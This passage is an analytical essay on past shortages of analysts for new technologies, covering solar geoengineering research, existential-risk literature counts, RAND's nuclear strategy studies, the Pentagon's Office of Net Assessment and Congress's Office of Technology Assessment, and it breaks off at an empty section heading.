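Solar geoengineering comes closest to the pattern the claim describes. It means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most often by releasing fine particles into the stratosphere. The idea is as old as climate policy. As the political scientist Ina Möller recounts in SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a collection of short essays by researchers, a panel advising the US president suggested in 1965 that spreading reflective particles over the oceans could offset warming. In 1983, the US Environmental Protection Agency considered putting sulphur in the stratosphere but thought it too uncertain. The National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering and argued that it might cost less than cutting emissions.

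Very little research followed. Many climate scientists feared that talk of a cheap remedy would weaken the case for cutting emissions, or that research would make deployment more likely. Govindasamy Bala, who began modelling the idea with Ken Caldeira in 1999, remembers the subject as taboo. Caldeira told him that their paper would either be forgotten or be celebrated in the distant future. When Ben Kravitz, another modeller, entered the field in 2007, he needed only a couple of days to read everything published on geoengineering.

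Paul Crutzen (2006), who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, wrote the essay that people credit with ending the taboo. He began by noting that sulphur particles from burning coal and oil damage health but also reflect sunlight, which offsets part of the warming from greenhouse gases, so cleaning the air makes the planet hotter. Crutzen much preferred to cut greenhouse gases, but he considered the attempts so far "grossly unsuccessful", so he proposed that scientists again explore putting sulphur into the stratosphere. The journal, *Climatic Change*, printed six critical commentaries alongside his essay.

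Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, found 16 publications on solar geoengineering in the eighteen years from 1990 to 2007, 15 in 2008 alone, and 49 in 2013. By early 2019, Burns, Chang and colleagues had collected more than 1,500 in *Solar Geoengineering Research Zotero Library*, by merging several earlier lists rather than repeating the same database search. The two totals therefore do not give a reliable growth rate, but the increase was clearly very large.

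It is harder to say whether Crutzen caused this. Publications on all kinds of climate engineering rose from 21 in 2007 to 72 in 2008, but most of the increase was in work on removing carbon dioxide, which his essay was not about. Möller points out that the US National Research Council, Britain's Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department had already organised workshops and reports in 2003 and 2004. She suspects that this activity mattered at least as much as a short essay, and that later researchers found a Nobel laureate a convenient figurehead. But Bala, who was working on the subject at the time, thinks the essay changed things abruptly. Crutzen probably lent respectability to work that was already beginning.

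The new field was small and lopsided. By 2013 it had 401 authors in 81 clusters, and one American centre for atmospheric research had contributed to 21 of the 193 papers. *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research* (Belter and Seidel, 2013) covered 750 articles on all kinds of climate engineering and found little collaboration between research groups. About 30% of the articles were editorials, letters, reviews or news items rather than original research, compared with 8% to 15% in related sciences. American researchers contributed to 366 of the articles, Indian researchers to 18 and Kenyan researchers to three.

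That last imbalance matters because the cooling can't be confined to the countries that did the research. A 2008 study led by Alan Robock found that particles released in the tropics or the Arctic could reduce rainfall and threaten food supplies in Asia and Africa. From 2018, a British non-profit now called the DEGREES Initiative gave grants to scientists in countries such as Bangladesh, Benin and Jamaica to model the effects on their own regions.

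In January 2022 Frank Biermann, a political scientist at Utrecht, and more than 60 other scholars called for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wanted governments to refuse public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments and grant no patents on it. They argued that no existing institution could govern it fairly, and that the prospect of using it gives polluters an excuse not to cut emissions. Most of their proposals aimed to stop the technology from being built, and they did not propose to stop climate modelling.

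The dispute continues in 2026, but now among people who have studied the subject. Mark Lawrence, who wrote one of the 2006 commentaries, says in SRM360's collection that research still suggests these methods could cool the planet by a degree or more, perhaps for much less than removing carbon dioxide would cost. Their effects on regional temperatures, rainfall and the ozone layer remain highly uncertain. Lawrence also notes that researchers have studied ethics, politics and public opinion alongside the physical science since the first large funding programmes, which he considers unusual for a major technology.

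Measured from 1965, the shortage of people analysing solar geoengineering lasted about four decades. It was partly deliberate, for reasons that serious people still defend. Few people were developing the technology either. Oldham and colleagues found only 28 related inventions in patent filings up to 2013, far fewer than the number of papers. Analysts were therefore few relative to the stakes, but developers were not outpacing them.

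### Dung beetles and human extinction

The best-known figures for a shortage concern catastrophe in general. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Nick Bostrom charted how many academic papers a search of the Scopus database returned for four phrases. "Dung beetle" and "Star Trek" each returned far more papers than "human extinction". *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, puts the numbers at 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction.

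A blog post, *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction?*, repeated Bostrom's count in February 2019 using Google Scholar. It found 1,830 papers since 2018 on dung beetles and 449 on human extinction. Adding "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" to the search raised the second figure to 940, but many of the papers in a sample of the results were unrelated to the subject. The first search gave a ratio of about 4 to 1, compared with at least 18 to 1 in Bostrom's count, but the databases differ, so this is poor evidence that the gap narrowed.

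These searches count uses of a phrase, not research on a subject. Someone who studies dung beetles can hardly avoid naming them, but a specialist in pandemics or nuclear war may spend a career on things that could kill billions without writing "human extinction". The counts also miss government work, much of which is secret. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more systematic search, which found 3,437 documents in ten clusters. That is a small literature, but far larger than the search for a single phrase suggested. Philanthropists have also given hundreds of millions of dollars to institutions that study existential risk, according to *Democratising Risk*.

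Bostrom offered an innocent explanation for part of the shortage: many of the key concepts were new, and until people had worked them out, there was little for more researchers to do.

### Why a shortage lasts

The blog post on the beetle count observes that a student who wants to study dung beetles can buy some traps and follow a professor to the nearest national park. But a student of human extinction finds few courses, few reliable methods and hardly any published lists of open questions. Because there are few supervisors, few students write theses on the subject, and universities then have few candidates to appoint as the next supervisors. Journals also struggle to find referees who know the subject.

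Simple arithmetic shows how hard this limit binds. Suppose each mentor can train c people at a time, training takes T years, and a share r of the trainees stay and become mentors themselves. Ignoring retirements, the number of mentors grows by a factor of 1 + cr every T years. Going from M mentors to N therefore takes

T × ln(N/M) / ln(1 + cr) years.

Suppose a field starts with ten mentors, each mentor trains two people every four years, and half of those trainees stay and become mentors. The number of mentors then doubles every four years and reaches 300 after about 20 years.

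| Starting mentors | Trainees per mentor | Share who become mentors | Years to reach 300 mentors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | One half | 20 |
| 10 | 2 | One quarter | 34 |
| 10 | 4 | One half | 12 |
| 50 | 2 | One half | 10 |

A donor who offered 500 scholarships in the first year would fill 20 of them. Money could also be used, for instance, to create posts so that more trainees stay, or to pay mentors to give up other duties and take larger groups, though at some point larger groups mean worse training. The quickest route in the table is to bring in 40 experienced people from neighbouring fields at the start. Solar geoengineering grew partly in this way. Its research networks combined established climate scientists who had moved into the subject with junior colleagues training in it, and annual publications more than tripled in the five years after 2008. However, experienced people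 who switch fields face the pivot penalty.

A useful method can also end a shortage. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. Climate models played a similar role in geoengineering by giving a graduate student an experiment to run. A subject with no such tool may stay short of people no matter how much concern it attracts. Relatedly, Bostrom warned that new money for studying catastrophe would flow to the smaller risks that established disciplines already know how to handle.

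The first few people in a field also influence what later researchers study. In their first geoengineering simulation, Bala and Caldeira reduced sunlight by 1.8%, enough to offset the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. This was a sensible first experiment that any climate modeller could repeat. But dimming the sun evenly is different from one government releasing particles at one latitude, and students who learned the subject from such simulations might be slow to ask who chooses the latitude. *Reflecting upon 10 Years of Geoengineering Research* (Boettcher and Schäfer, 2017) argues more broadly that the field's focus on speculative futures has shaped how scientists, policymakers and the public imagine the technology. A larger field would include more people with a reason to object to its starting assumptions.

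### The atomic exception

The strongest evidence against a general shortage comes from the months after Hiroshima. The atomic bomb was as disruptive as any weapon in history, and people began to debate its consequences almost immediately. Scientists who had built it founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* before the end of 1945. By March 1946, after about two months' work, five State Department consultants including Robert Oppenheimer had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from secretly making bombs, and that an international authority should own the dangerous parts of the industry.

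Two cities lay in ruins, so nobody could dismiss the subject as speculative. People may also have found it easier than they do now to believe that the world could change completely, since a fifty-year-old in 1945 had lived through two world wars, the collapse of several empires and the arrival of the car and the radio. But the debate did not last in that form. The consultants went back to their jobs, and the United Nations failed to agree on a version of their plan. There were plenty of ideas in 1946, but not enough people with time to develop them.

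The journalist Robert Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, thinks that the atomic age produced creative and even enlightened thinking about security, while AI has so far had roughly the opposite effect on the American foreign-policy establishment. His main evidence is a podcast episode about Mythos, an Anthropic AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two former senior officials discussed the model for the whole episode without mentioning any kind of international agreement on AI cyberweapons, though they did discuss norms and doubted that norms would help. Wright argues that early nuclear strategists would have seen at once that both superpowers could lose and so had something to negotiate about.

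Wright may be correct about those officials, but two podcast guests are a small sample of an establishment, and his comparison is uneven. His example of nuclear wisdom is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles so that neither would be tempted to strike first. They signed it in 1972, 27 years after the first bomb. The same interval after GPT-3 would end in 2047. People also remember the best nuclear thinkers and have forgotten the rest, whereas anyone who follows AI today hears the good and the bad. Wright cites a widely discussed paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, on why a country falling behind in AI might attack before its rival's lead becomes decisive. That is the kind of reasoning he says is missing, though he found it outside the establishment he was criticising.

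## How did civilians come to do the thinking on nuclear strategy?

Bernard Brodie, a political scientist at Yale who had written two books on sea power, was among the first to work out what the atomic bomb meant for war. Yale circulated his paper *The Atomic Bomb and American Security* in November 1945, and he developed it the next year in *The Absolute Weapon*, a book he edited. At the time, officers planned wars and historians wrote about them afterwards, and Brodie later remarked that few other civilians had cared about military strategy.

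Brodie's argument began with air defence. On one day in August 1944, British defences stopped 97 of the 101 flying bombs heading for London. He pointed out that the same defence would have failed if the other four had been atomic bombs. Since no defence could be perfect, a country's best protection was an attacker's fear of atomic retaliation. A country that could already ruin its enemy would gain little from tripling its stockpile. He concluded that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but now it "must be to avert them". Deterrence would work only if a country's bombs could survive an attack.

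Brodie had no way to check whether any country met that condition. In his 1949 essay "Strategy as a Science", he complained that officers learned strategy as a handful of maxims, such as concentrating one's force, which are sensible but don't help anyone decide how many bombers to buy. He wanted methods like those of economics. Because military budgets are limited, every purchase rules out another, and an economist would ask where the next dollar does the most good. For example, an air force with a thousand bombers and no radar may gain more from a radar station than from another bomber. Brodie thought officers had little training for such work because their careers rewarded command rather than scholarship.

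### How RAND began

The Second World War had given generals a reason to trust civilian scientists. American Heritage's *The Birth of the RAND Corporation* (1983) describes how the physicist Patrick Blackett improved British air attacks on German submarines. Aircrews set their depth charges to explode 100 feet down, because the average submarine had time to dive that far. But they could no longer see where a submarine was at that depth, so they usually missed. They could hit submarines they surprised near the surface, so Blackett's group recommended setting the charges to 25 feet. German losses rose so sharply that captured sailors thought the British had a new explosive.

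General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, feared that these scientists would go back to universities and industry when the war ended. A university could not easily handle secrets, and the civil service paid too little. In the autumn of 1945 he therefore gave $10 million left over from his wartime research budget to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in California. This was enough to support the group for several years without pressure to show early results. The group was called RAND, for "research and development". General Curtis LeMay, its first Air Force overseer, joked that the name should stand for "Research and No Development" because it never produced a weapon.

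RAND advised the Air Force on which aircraft to buy, which was awkward while it was part of Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer. In May 1948 it left Douglas and became a non-profit corporation. The Ford Foundation lent it working capital and guaranteed a bank loan, though the Air Force contract still paid for nearly all the work.

RAND had a staff of 150 by the autumn of 1947, mostly engineers, mathematicians and physicists. Olaf Helmer, a mathematician there, suggested that military problems also needed economists and political scientists. John Williams, who ran the mathematics division, took up the idea because he was fascinated by game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. Applying it to real conflicts required working out what the players wanted. The engineers considered social science soft, but Williams won the argument and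 held a recruiting conference in New York in September 1947. Charles Hitch came to run economics. Brodie was at RAND from 1951 to 1966, according to INFORMS's *Bernard Brodie at RAND*.

The contract let the staff choose many of their own questions. The founders believed RAND would serve the Air Force well if it had access at every level and "maximum freedom to set and pursue research goals", as RAND (1996) put it in a retrospective account. One study shows the value and the limits of that freedom. In 1951 Ernst Plesset, a RAND physicist, learned from friends at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory that a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Without waiting for an order, he persuaded RAND's president and the laboratory's director to let a small team study the bomb's consequences before officials heard that it would work.

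Plesset drew circles showing how far blast, heat and radiation would reach, and his colleagues laid them over maps. Hitch found that 55 bombs of 20 megatons each would destroy the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. Even attacks designed to hit industry and spare civilians would kill ten or eleven million. Jim Lipp, who directed RAND's missile work, calculated that using the bombs on a European battlefield would kill nearly two million people at best. He left the project after three weeks. Brodie concluded that bombing Soviet cities would be national suicide, because the Soviet Union would reply in kind.

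By March 1952 Plesset was briefing the secretaries of defence and state. Few analysts of any technology have reached such an audience so early. But the remaining team members hardly discussed whether the United States should build the bomb. They assumed that the Soviet Union could build one and that America had to get it first.

### The bomber bases

RAND's best-known study began when the Air Staff wanted advice on its overseas airfields. Hitch offered the problem to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who at first found it dull. Wohlstetter asked which way of basing the bombers would let them destroy the most targets for a given cost in a war where the Soviet Union was also attacking the bases, rather than taking the obvious approach of looking for the cheapest set of airfields.

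*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954) started from an earlier Air Force plan for 1956. The force would have about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, and some 300 older heavy bombers. Most would spend peacetime on 30 American bases. When war began, the combat-ready B-47s would fly to a network of about 70 bases abroad. They needed these bases because a B-47 could strike targets only within 1,750 nautical miles if it was to return without refuelling, and the American bases were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 miles from the Soviet industrial heartland.

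The team looked at how far each base was from its targets, gaps in the Soviet air defences, its supplies and Soviet bombers. A base near the Soviet border shortened the flight to the target, but also the enemy's flight to the base. The team compared four systems, all using the same bombers, to see how these effects combined.

| Where the bombers operate in wartime | Main advantage | Main weakness | Result |
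| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overseas bases near the Soviet Union | Short missions | Bombers exposed on the ground to repeated attack | Middling against a light Soviet attack, about as costly as air refuelling against a heavier one |
| Overseas bases further back | Fewer Soviet aircraft can reach them | Still too little warning, and longer missions | Worst of the four |
| American bases, with refuelling in the air | Safer bases | Enormous tanker fleet | Very expensive |
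| American bases, with brief overseas stops for fuel | Safer bases and cheap extra range | Many extra airfields to prepare | Best of the four |

Tankers could extend a bomber's range, but the cost rose steeply with distance. Reaching a target 3,600 miles away cost three times as much as reaching one at 1,750 miles, a target at 4,200 miles five times as much, and one at 5,200 miles ten times. A ground refuelling stop added only about 15% to the three-year cost of a group of bombers, before allowing for defence and damage. In one comparison, a campaign to destroy 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets cost 3.2 times as much with air refuelling as with ground refuelling.

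The estimates of the bombers' vulnerability were more alarming. Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that a surprise Soviet strike with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers while they were still in the United States. With enough warning, crews could fly most of them away, and losses would fall below 20%. But many bases were too close to the edge of the planned radar network to get that warning.

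Evacuation was rarely possible overseas. Five-sixths of the planned bases there were within 100 miles of the sea, so attackers could arrive with little notice. A single 40-kiloton bomb of ordinary accuracy would destroy or seriously damage at least 80% of the aircraft exposed on most of these bases.

The team tested whether better defences could save the overseas bases. Adding radar, interceptors and blast protection raised the cost per bomber bought by 30% but cut the cost per surviving bomber by 35%. The cost per surviving bomber is the cost per bomber bought divided by the share that survive, so that share must have doubled (1.30 / 0.65 = 2).

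Wohlstetter and his colleagues still preferred to keep the bombers in America, because the Soviet Union could answer every such improvement, for example by doubling its bombs if the Air Force doubled its bases. A bomber that stopped near Soviet territory for only two or three hours was much harder to hit, however many bombs the enemy had. They admitted that nobody reliably knew what Soviet forces would be like in 1956, so they favoured the system that would suffer least if their guess was wrong. This resembles Collingridge's later advice to choose technologies that tolerate mistakes.

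According to RAND's own history, the study began in the summer of 1951, sped up in 1952 at the request of General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, and finished its first phase in 1953. Even a good report could easily have been filed away and ignored, but the team briefed the Air Staff and commands more than ninety times, by the usual count. The repetition mattered because the conclusions implied that the Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, had planned badly. When officers raised objections at one briefing, the team had answers ready for the next.

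Late in 1953 the Air Force's leaders accepted that planners had to take vulnerability into account, and that overseas bases should serve mainly for refuelling. The study's effect is harder to judge. Wohlstetter and his colleagues wrote that current plans already contained many elements of their preferred system and were moving closer to it. The Strategic Air Command then bought hundreds of jet tankers and came to rely heavily on the air refuelling that the study had found so expensive. It also kept part of its force ready to take off within minutes. This was a different way to get bombers off the ground before an attack, but it served the purpose the study had identified.

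### Second strikes and nervous governments

The recommendations soon went out of date. *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* (Wohlstetter and Hoffman, 1954) warned that the defences planned or recommended for the 1950s would be useless against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with essentially no warning. The Soviet Union might have such missiles by the end of the decade. Wohlstetter's team had judged the bases by how much of the force would be left after an enemy attack, and that test outlasted the recommendations.

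Strategists came to say that a force had a second-strike capability if it could absorb a surprise attack and still do unacceptable damage in return. A force that could do great damage only by attacking first had a first-strike capability. Wohlstetter brought the distinction to a wide readership in "The Delicate Balance of Terror", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1959. He argued that a retaliating force must survive the attack, then receive its orders, reach enemy territory, get through the defences and destroy its targets. He was replying to the many people who assumed that war had become impossible because both sides had hydrogen bombs.

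The chances of success at each stage of a retaliatory strike multiply, so one weak stage can make the whole strike fail. Suppose a country has 1,000 bombers, and 20% survive a surprise attack. If 90% of the survivors receive their orders, 80% of those reach enemy territory, and 60% of those get through the defences, about 86 bombers are left.

1,000 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 86

If better protection raises the bombers' survival rate to 80%, about 346 get through. Without that protection, the country would need about 4,000 bombers to get the same number through. These numbers are invented, but they show why Wohlstetter distrusted simple counts of weapons.

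Readers sometimes took Wohlstetter to mean that America should bring its forces home. In a reply to an Air Force general, printed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, he called overseas bases "indispensable" and explained that his article had dealt only with their use in supporting the deterrent force.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who spent a year at RAND starting in 1958, asked how two frightened governments would behave if their nuclear forces were vulnerable to attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, and the burglar would be happy to leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way.

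A simplified calculation shows the danger. Let A be the loss a country expects if it strikes first and suffers whatever retaliation the enemy can still manage. Let B be its loss if the enemy strikes first, and q the probability that the enemy is about to do so. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, the expected loss from waiting is qB. Striking first then looks better when

q > A / B

If the enemy's bombers are easy to destroy on the ground, striking first might lead to 20 million deaths, and being struck first to 100 million. A government that thinks an enemy attack is 21% likely would then have a reason to strike first. If both sides' forces can survive a first strike, striking first might lead to 90 million deaths, and the government would have to be more than 90% sure that the enemy was going to attack. The enemy is making the same calculation, so when one side becomes more afraid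 of an attack, the other has more reason to expect one.

Crisis stability is the idea that neither side should gain much by attacking first, even in an emergency. It led to the odd conclusion that Americans were safer if Soviet missiles were safe from American attack. It also gave a reason not to defend cities, and that reasoning was behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Brodie's 1945 paper had already contained the principle of retaliation, but RAND's analysts turned it into questions that officials could ask about a particular missile or airfield.

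### What the critics found wrong

Warren Weaver, a mathematician who advised RAND, told its 1947 conference that everyone present was surely devoted to "what can broadly be called the rational life". Critics thought RAND had assumed the same of its enemies. Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations, joked that the "strategic man" of deterrence theory turned out to be "a university professor of unusual intellectual subtlety". In *Deadly Logic* (1966), the political theorist Philip Green argued that deterrence theorists presented political judgements as scientific results. A calculation can show that a Soviet attack would succeed, but whether Soviet leaders would risk their country on it depends on their politics and fears.

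RAND's own staff had found early evidence of the problem. In 1950 two of its mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, devised the game now called the prisoner's dilemma. Each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play it a hundred times. Theory predicted constant betrayal, but both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds. One player, John Williams, had done more than anyone to bring game theory to RAND. The mathematician John Nash objected that a hundred linked rounds are one long game, in which players can reward and punish each other. His objection was sound, but the Cold War also involved repeated, linked decisions, so a model of a single round was a poor guide to it.

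American Heritage overstates the case when it calls game theory the perfect intellectual rationale for the Cold War, on the grounds that it made distrust look like a mathematical axiom. Schelling used games to show why enemies share an interest in avoiding war, and he became an advocate of arms control. The bases study drew more on geography and cost accounting than on game theory.

The Vietnam War did more damage to RAND's reputation. After 1961 several of its analysts, including Hitch, joined Robert McNamara's Defense Department, where they applied the methods of the bases study to budgets with some success. War against a guerrilla movement was harder to put into numbers. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965, officials hoped to raise the pressure step by step until its leaders decided the war was not worth the losses. This strategy resembled Schelling's ideas about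 coercion, but the leaders were willing to accept far greater losses than the planners had expected.

RAND also interviewed prisoners and defectors in South Vietnam for the Pentagon. An early team, led by Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, described a disciplined and committed enemy. Leon Gouré, who took over the project, reported that air attacks were wearing down the guerrillas' morale. This pleased the Air Force, which was carrying out the attacks. Konrad Kellen, a colleague, later read the interviews and concluded that the enemy would not break. RAND's own staff had therefore reached the better answer, but for a while Gouré's briefings got more attention. Alex Abella, a journalist who wrote a history of RAND, sees in this a wider habit of giving more weight to what can be counted than to what people believe and are willing to die for.

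The dispute over the interviews points to the risk of capture. RAND depended on the Air Force for most of its early income and nearly all of its secret information. Jean-Loup Samaan, a political scientist who has also written a history of RAND, stresses how closely its expertise was tied to the Air Force's needs. Analysts could and did tell the Air Force that it had put its bombers in the wrong place. They were less likely to say that the country needed fewer bombers, or that the Army should get the money.

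Secrecy made mistakes harder to catch. The bases study was secret, so independent scholars could not check its estimates of Soviet strength. Even inside RAND, an electronic door separated the physicists from everyone else, and some people who did calculations for the hydrogen bomb study did not know the study existed. Congress and the public mostly heard conclusions without the analysis behind them. In the late 1950s they were also told that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful that could reach America. Wohlstetter's warning about vulnerable forces did not depend on that supposed gap, but fear of the gap gave his warning much of its urgency, and voters could not tell the two claims apart.

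### The case for RAND

RAND's critics found it harder to show who would have done better. Bull, despite his joke, wrote largely in the strategists' defence. He thought they had offered governments reasoned choices where there might otherwise have been only drift. The officers who planned to send most of the bomber force to exposed airfields had never calculated what would happen if the enemy attacked first, and their method was no wiser or more humane than RAND's.

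RAND's analysts did criticise each other's work, even if outsiders could not. A separate team at RAND confirmed the part of the bases study that dealt with bombers in the United States. Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked more than thirty colleagues for criticism and advice in a later paper, *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* (1959), among them Brodie, Hitch, Schelling and Gouré. A university economist of the time would have been lucky to get comments from so many disciplines. But they all worked for the same organisation and relied on much the same intelligence, so they could share a mistaken assumption without anyone noticing.

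It is unclear whether the main concepts would have appeared without RAND. Brodie had the central idea at Yale in 1945, and the economist Jacob Viner was making similar points that autumn. The US Navy developed missile submarines, the most secure second-strike force, partly because it wanted its own nuclear role. The Soviet Union had nothing like RAND's independent civilian analysts, yet it also put missiles in hardened silos and submarines. Once both sides had large arsenals, somebody would surely have noticed that a force the enemy could destroy on the ground would not deter an attack.

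Without RAND, this analysis might have come at a different time. The argument that America needed a force able to survive an attack appeared in print in 1945, but about seven years passed before anyone calculated that most of its bombers might not survive one. Several people then spent two years studying radar coverage, runway costs and bomb damage, and many more months persuading the Air Force. RAND made this possible by paying their salaries. People may have such ideas without a special institution, but they are much less likely to do years of calculation without one. Foundations later paid universities to study security as well. Wallsten wants to repeat the RAND model for AI.

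### The Office of Net Assessment

Andrew Marshall, one of the RAND colleagues whom Wohlstetter and Rowen thanked, brought part of this tradition into the government. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte, 2015) recounts that he joined RAND in 1949, worked briefly for Henry Kissinger at the White House, and became the first director of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in October 1973. He ran the office until he retired in January 2015, aged 93.

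A net assessment compares two sides over a long period instead of choosing between weapons. The Pentagon's description, *Office of the Director of Net Assessment*, asks the director to compare the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American forces with those of other countries. Besides counting each side's tanks, as an ordinary comparison might, Marshall's staff would ask how well each side maintained them and trained the crews, what it had given up to pay for them, and what its officers habitually got wrong. They looked for lasting differences between the two sides that a government could exploit or ought to worry about. Marshall wanted them to diagnose the competition and let the secretary of defence decide what to do about it.

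In the early 1970s, the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 6% of its national output on defence. Marshall thought this was far too low. The agency roughly doubled its estimate in 1976, but he still thought the true burden was higher. This mattered for American strategy as a whole, because a rival that has to spend twice as much of its economy to keep up is much less likely to be able to keep competing.

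The office had only about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to Andrew Krepinevich, who once worked there. In a defence of the office published by the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), he credited its staff with foreseeing China's military challenge decades in advance. Chinese officers also read Marshall closely. Schutte quotes General Chen Zhou, the main author of several Chinese defence white papers, as saying that they translated every word Marshall wrote.

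On 13 March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office closed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that his memo also asked for a plan, due within 30 days, to rebuild it around his priorities. Small Wars Journal (2025) reported that the civilian staff would move to other Pentagon jobs and the officers would return to their services. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, told Fox News (2025) that he welcomed the saving of more than $20 million a year. He had pressed the office for years about its contracts, including payments to an academic who had also informed for the FBI on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

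Supporters and sceptics of the Office of Net Assessment disagreed about what the Pentagon lost by closing it. Yang (2025), in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment*, considered the closure partly political and warned that short-term priorities would crowd out the study of Chinese strategy. The military historian Christopher Lawrence, whose institute had once worked for the office, wrote in *The Closing of OSD Net Assessment* (2025) that Marshall had produced plenty of analysis but no net assessments, and that the military's joint staff was rumoured to have taken over the job. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report, described high-risk research that sometimes had no tangible results. Outsiders cannot easily settle the argument because most of the assessments are secret.

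The *Washington Post* reported in October 2025 that Hegseth had restored the Office of Net Assessment in a reduced form, but a Department of Defense (2026) list of senior officials, dated April, includes Net Assessment under "Former and Disestablished Positions". Both may be accurate if the office has reopened without a director who reports to the secretary, but the list does not show whether this happened.

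## What did the US Congress gain from its Office of Technology Assessment?

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised congressional committees on new technologies from the early 1970s until Congress closed it in 1995. It cost about as much as the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which was closed thirty years later, in 2025. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa, who welcomed the closure of the Pentagon's office, had sat on OTA's board and argued for keeping OTA.

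Congress created OTA in October 1972. Emilio Daddario, who introduced the first bill, wanted early warning of the harm technology might do, especially to the environment. But Kunkle concludes that most of Daddario's colleagues cared more about getting technical advice that did not come from the executive branch. Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, sees its creation, like that of the Congressional Budget Office, as part of a wider effort by Congress to reassert itself against President Nixon.

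Daddario's original aim alarmed some business leaders, who called it "technology arrestment". Other critics thought existing agencies could do the work for less. Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected when a committee report called the office's board a "policymaking body", and the bill's managers assured him it would make no policy for Congress. By then they were describing an office that would answer committees' questions.

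Kunkle argues that this tight control made OTA an information service rather than an independent source of warnings. Committees mostly ask about problems they already have, so such a service is poorly suited to catching a transformative technology early. Assessors elsewhere worked in much the same way. In 1975 Ronald May, who chaired the American Bar Association's science section, cited a survey in which nine out of ten technology assessments had started from a problem and only one from a new technology.

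### How an assessment worked

According to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three members from each party in each chamber. Each party therefore had six votes regardless of election results, and neither could carry a vote alone. The director sat on the board without a vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years.

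Only a committee chair, the board or the director could start an assessment. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee.

The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes a typical case. In 1980 Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, to commercial explosives. Police would recover the markers from bombing debris and trace the explosive to its buyer. Manufacturers said this would be expensive and would not work. Police forces, airport-safety officials and weapons engineers also had views, and each knew part of the answer.

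The office's staff usually turned a committee's request into a proposal, and the board decided whether to approve it. For a full assessment, the staff then recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people from groups with a stake in the result. The panel criticised the plan and the drafts, which allowed a manufacturer, for example, to put the industry's case to the staff. Panel members did not have to agree, and they could not veto a finding or block the report.

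OTA's analysts mostly gathered and weighed existing evidence, with help from contractors, because the law barred the office from running laboratories. For the taggants study, they had to find out whether the markers would survive an explosion, whether police would learn anything useful from them, and what the system would cost. Outside reviewers checked drafts before OTA released its reports.

OTA's analysts found that taggants could help the police, but they had concerns about safety and cost. They described Congress's options and the drawbacks of each without recommending one. Congress decided not to require taggants. The manufacturers had wanted that outcome, but because of OTA's analysis, members did not have to rely on the manufacturers' claims.

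Jon Peha, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explained in 2006 that members liked this format because many of them would rather see the arguments for each option than be told what to do. The National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, usually assemble experts to agree on a recommendation instead. A board split evenly between the parties could also accept a list of options more easily than a recommendation.

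### Staff, money and output

OTA produced about 750 publications, roughly 34 a year, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. Full assessments took an average of 18 months, according to *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019). OTA's budget rose from $2 million in 1974 to $22 million in 1995, before a cut during that year reduced it to $21.3 million. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) gives a peak of $35 million in 1992, but that figure is in 2019 dollars.

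The published staff figures also conflict. Duffany gives nearly 150 people, while Graves and Schuman give about 200. The Congressional Research Service found that the counting method in the government's budget documents had changed. Congress capped the office at 143 employees from 1985 to 1995, and OTA reported exactly 143 every year until 1991. The reported figure then jumped to 193 in 1992 and 210 in 1993, despite the cap. The later figures most likely include contractors. If so, OTA had at most 143 employees, plus contractors doing the work of another 50 to 70 people.

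### What the reports changed

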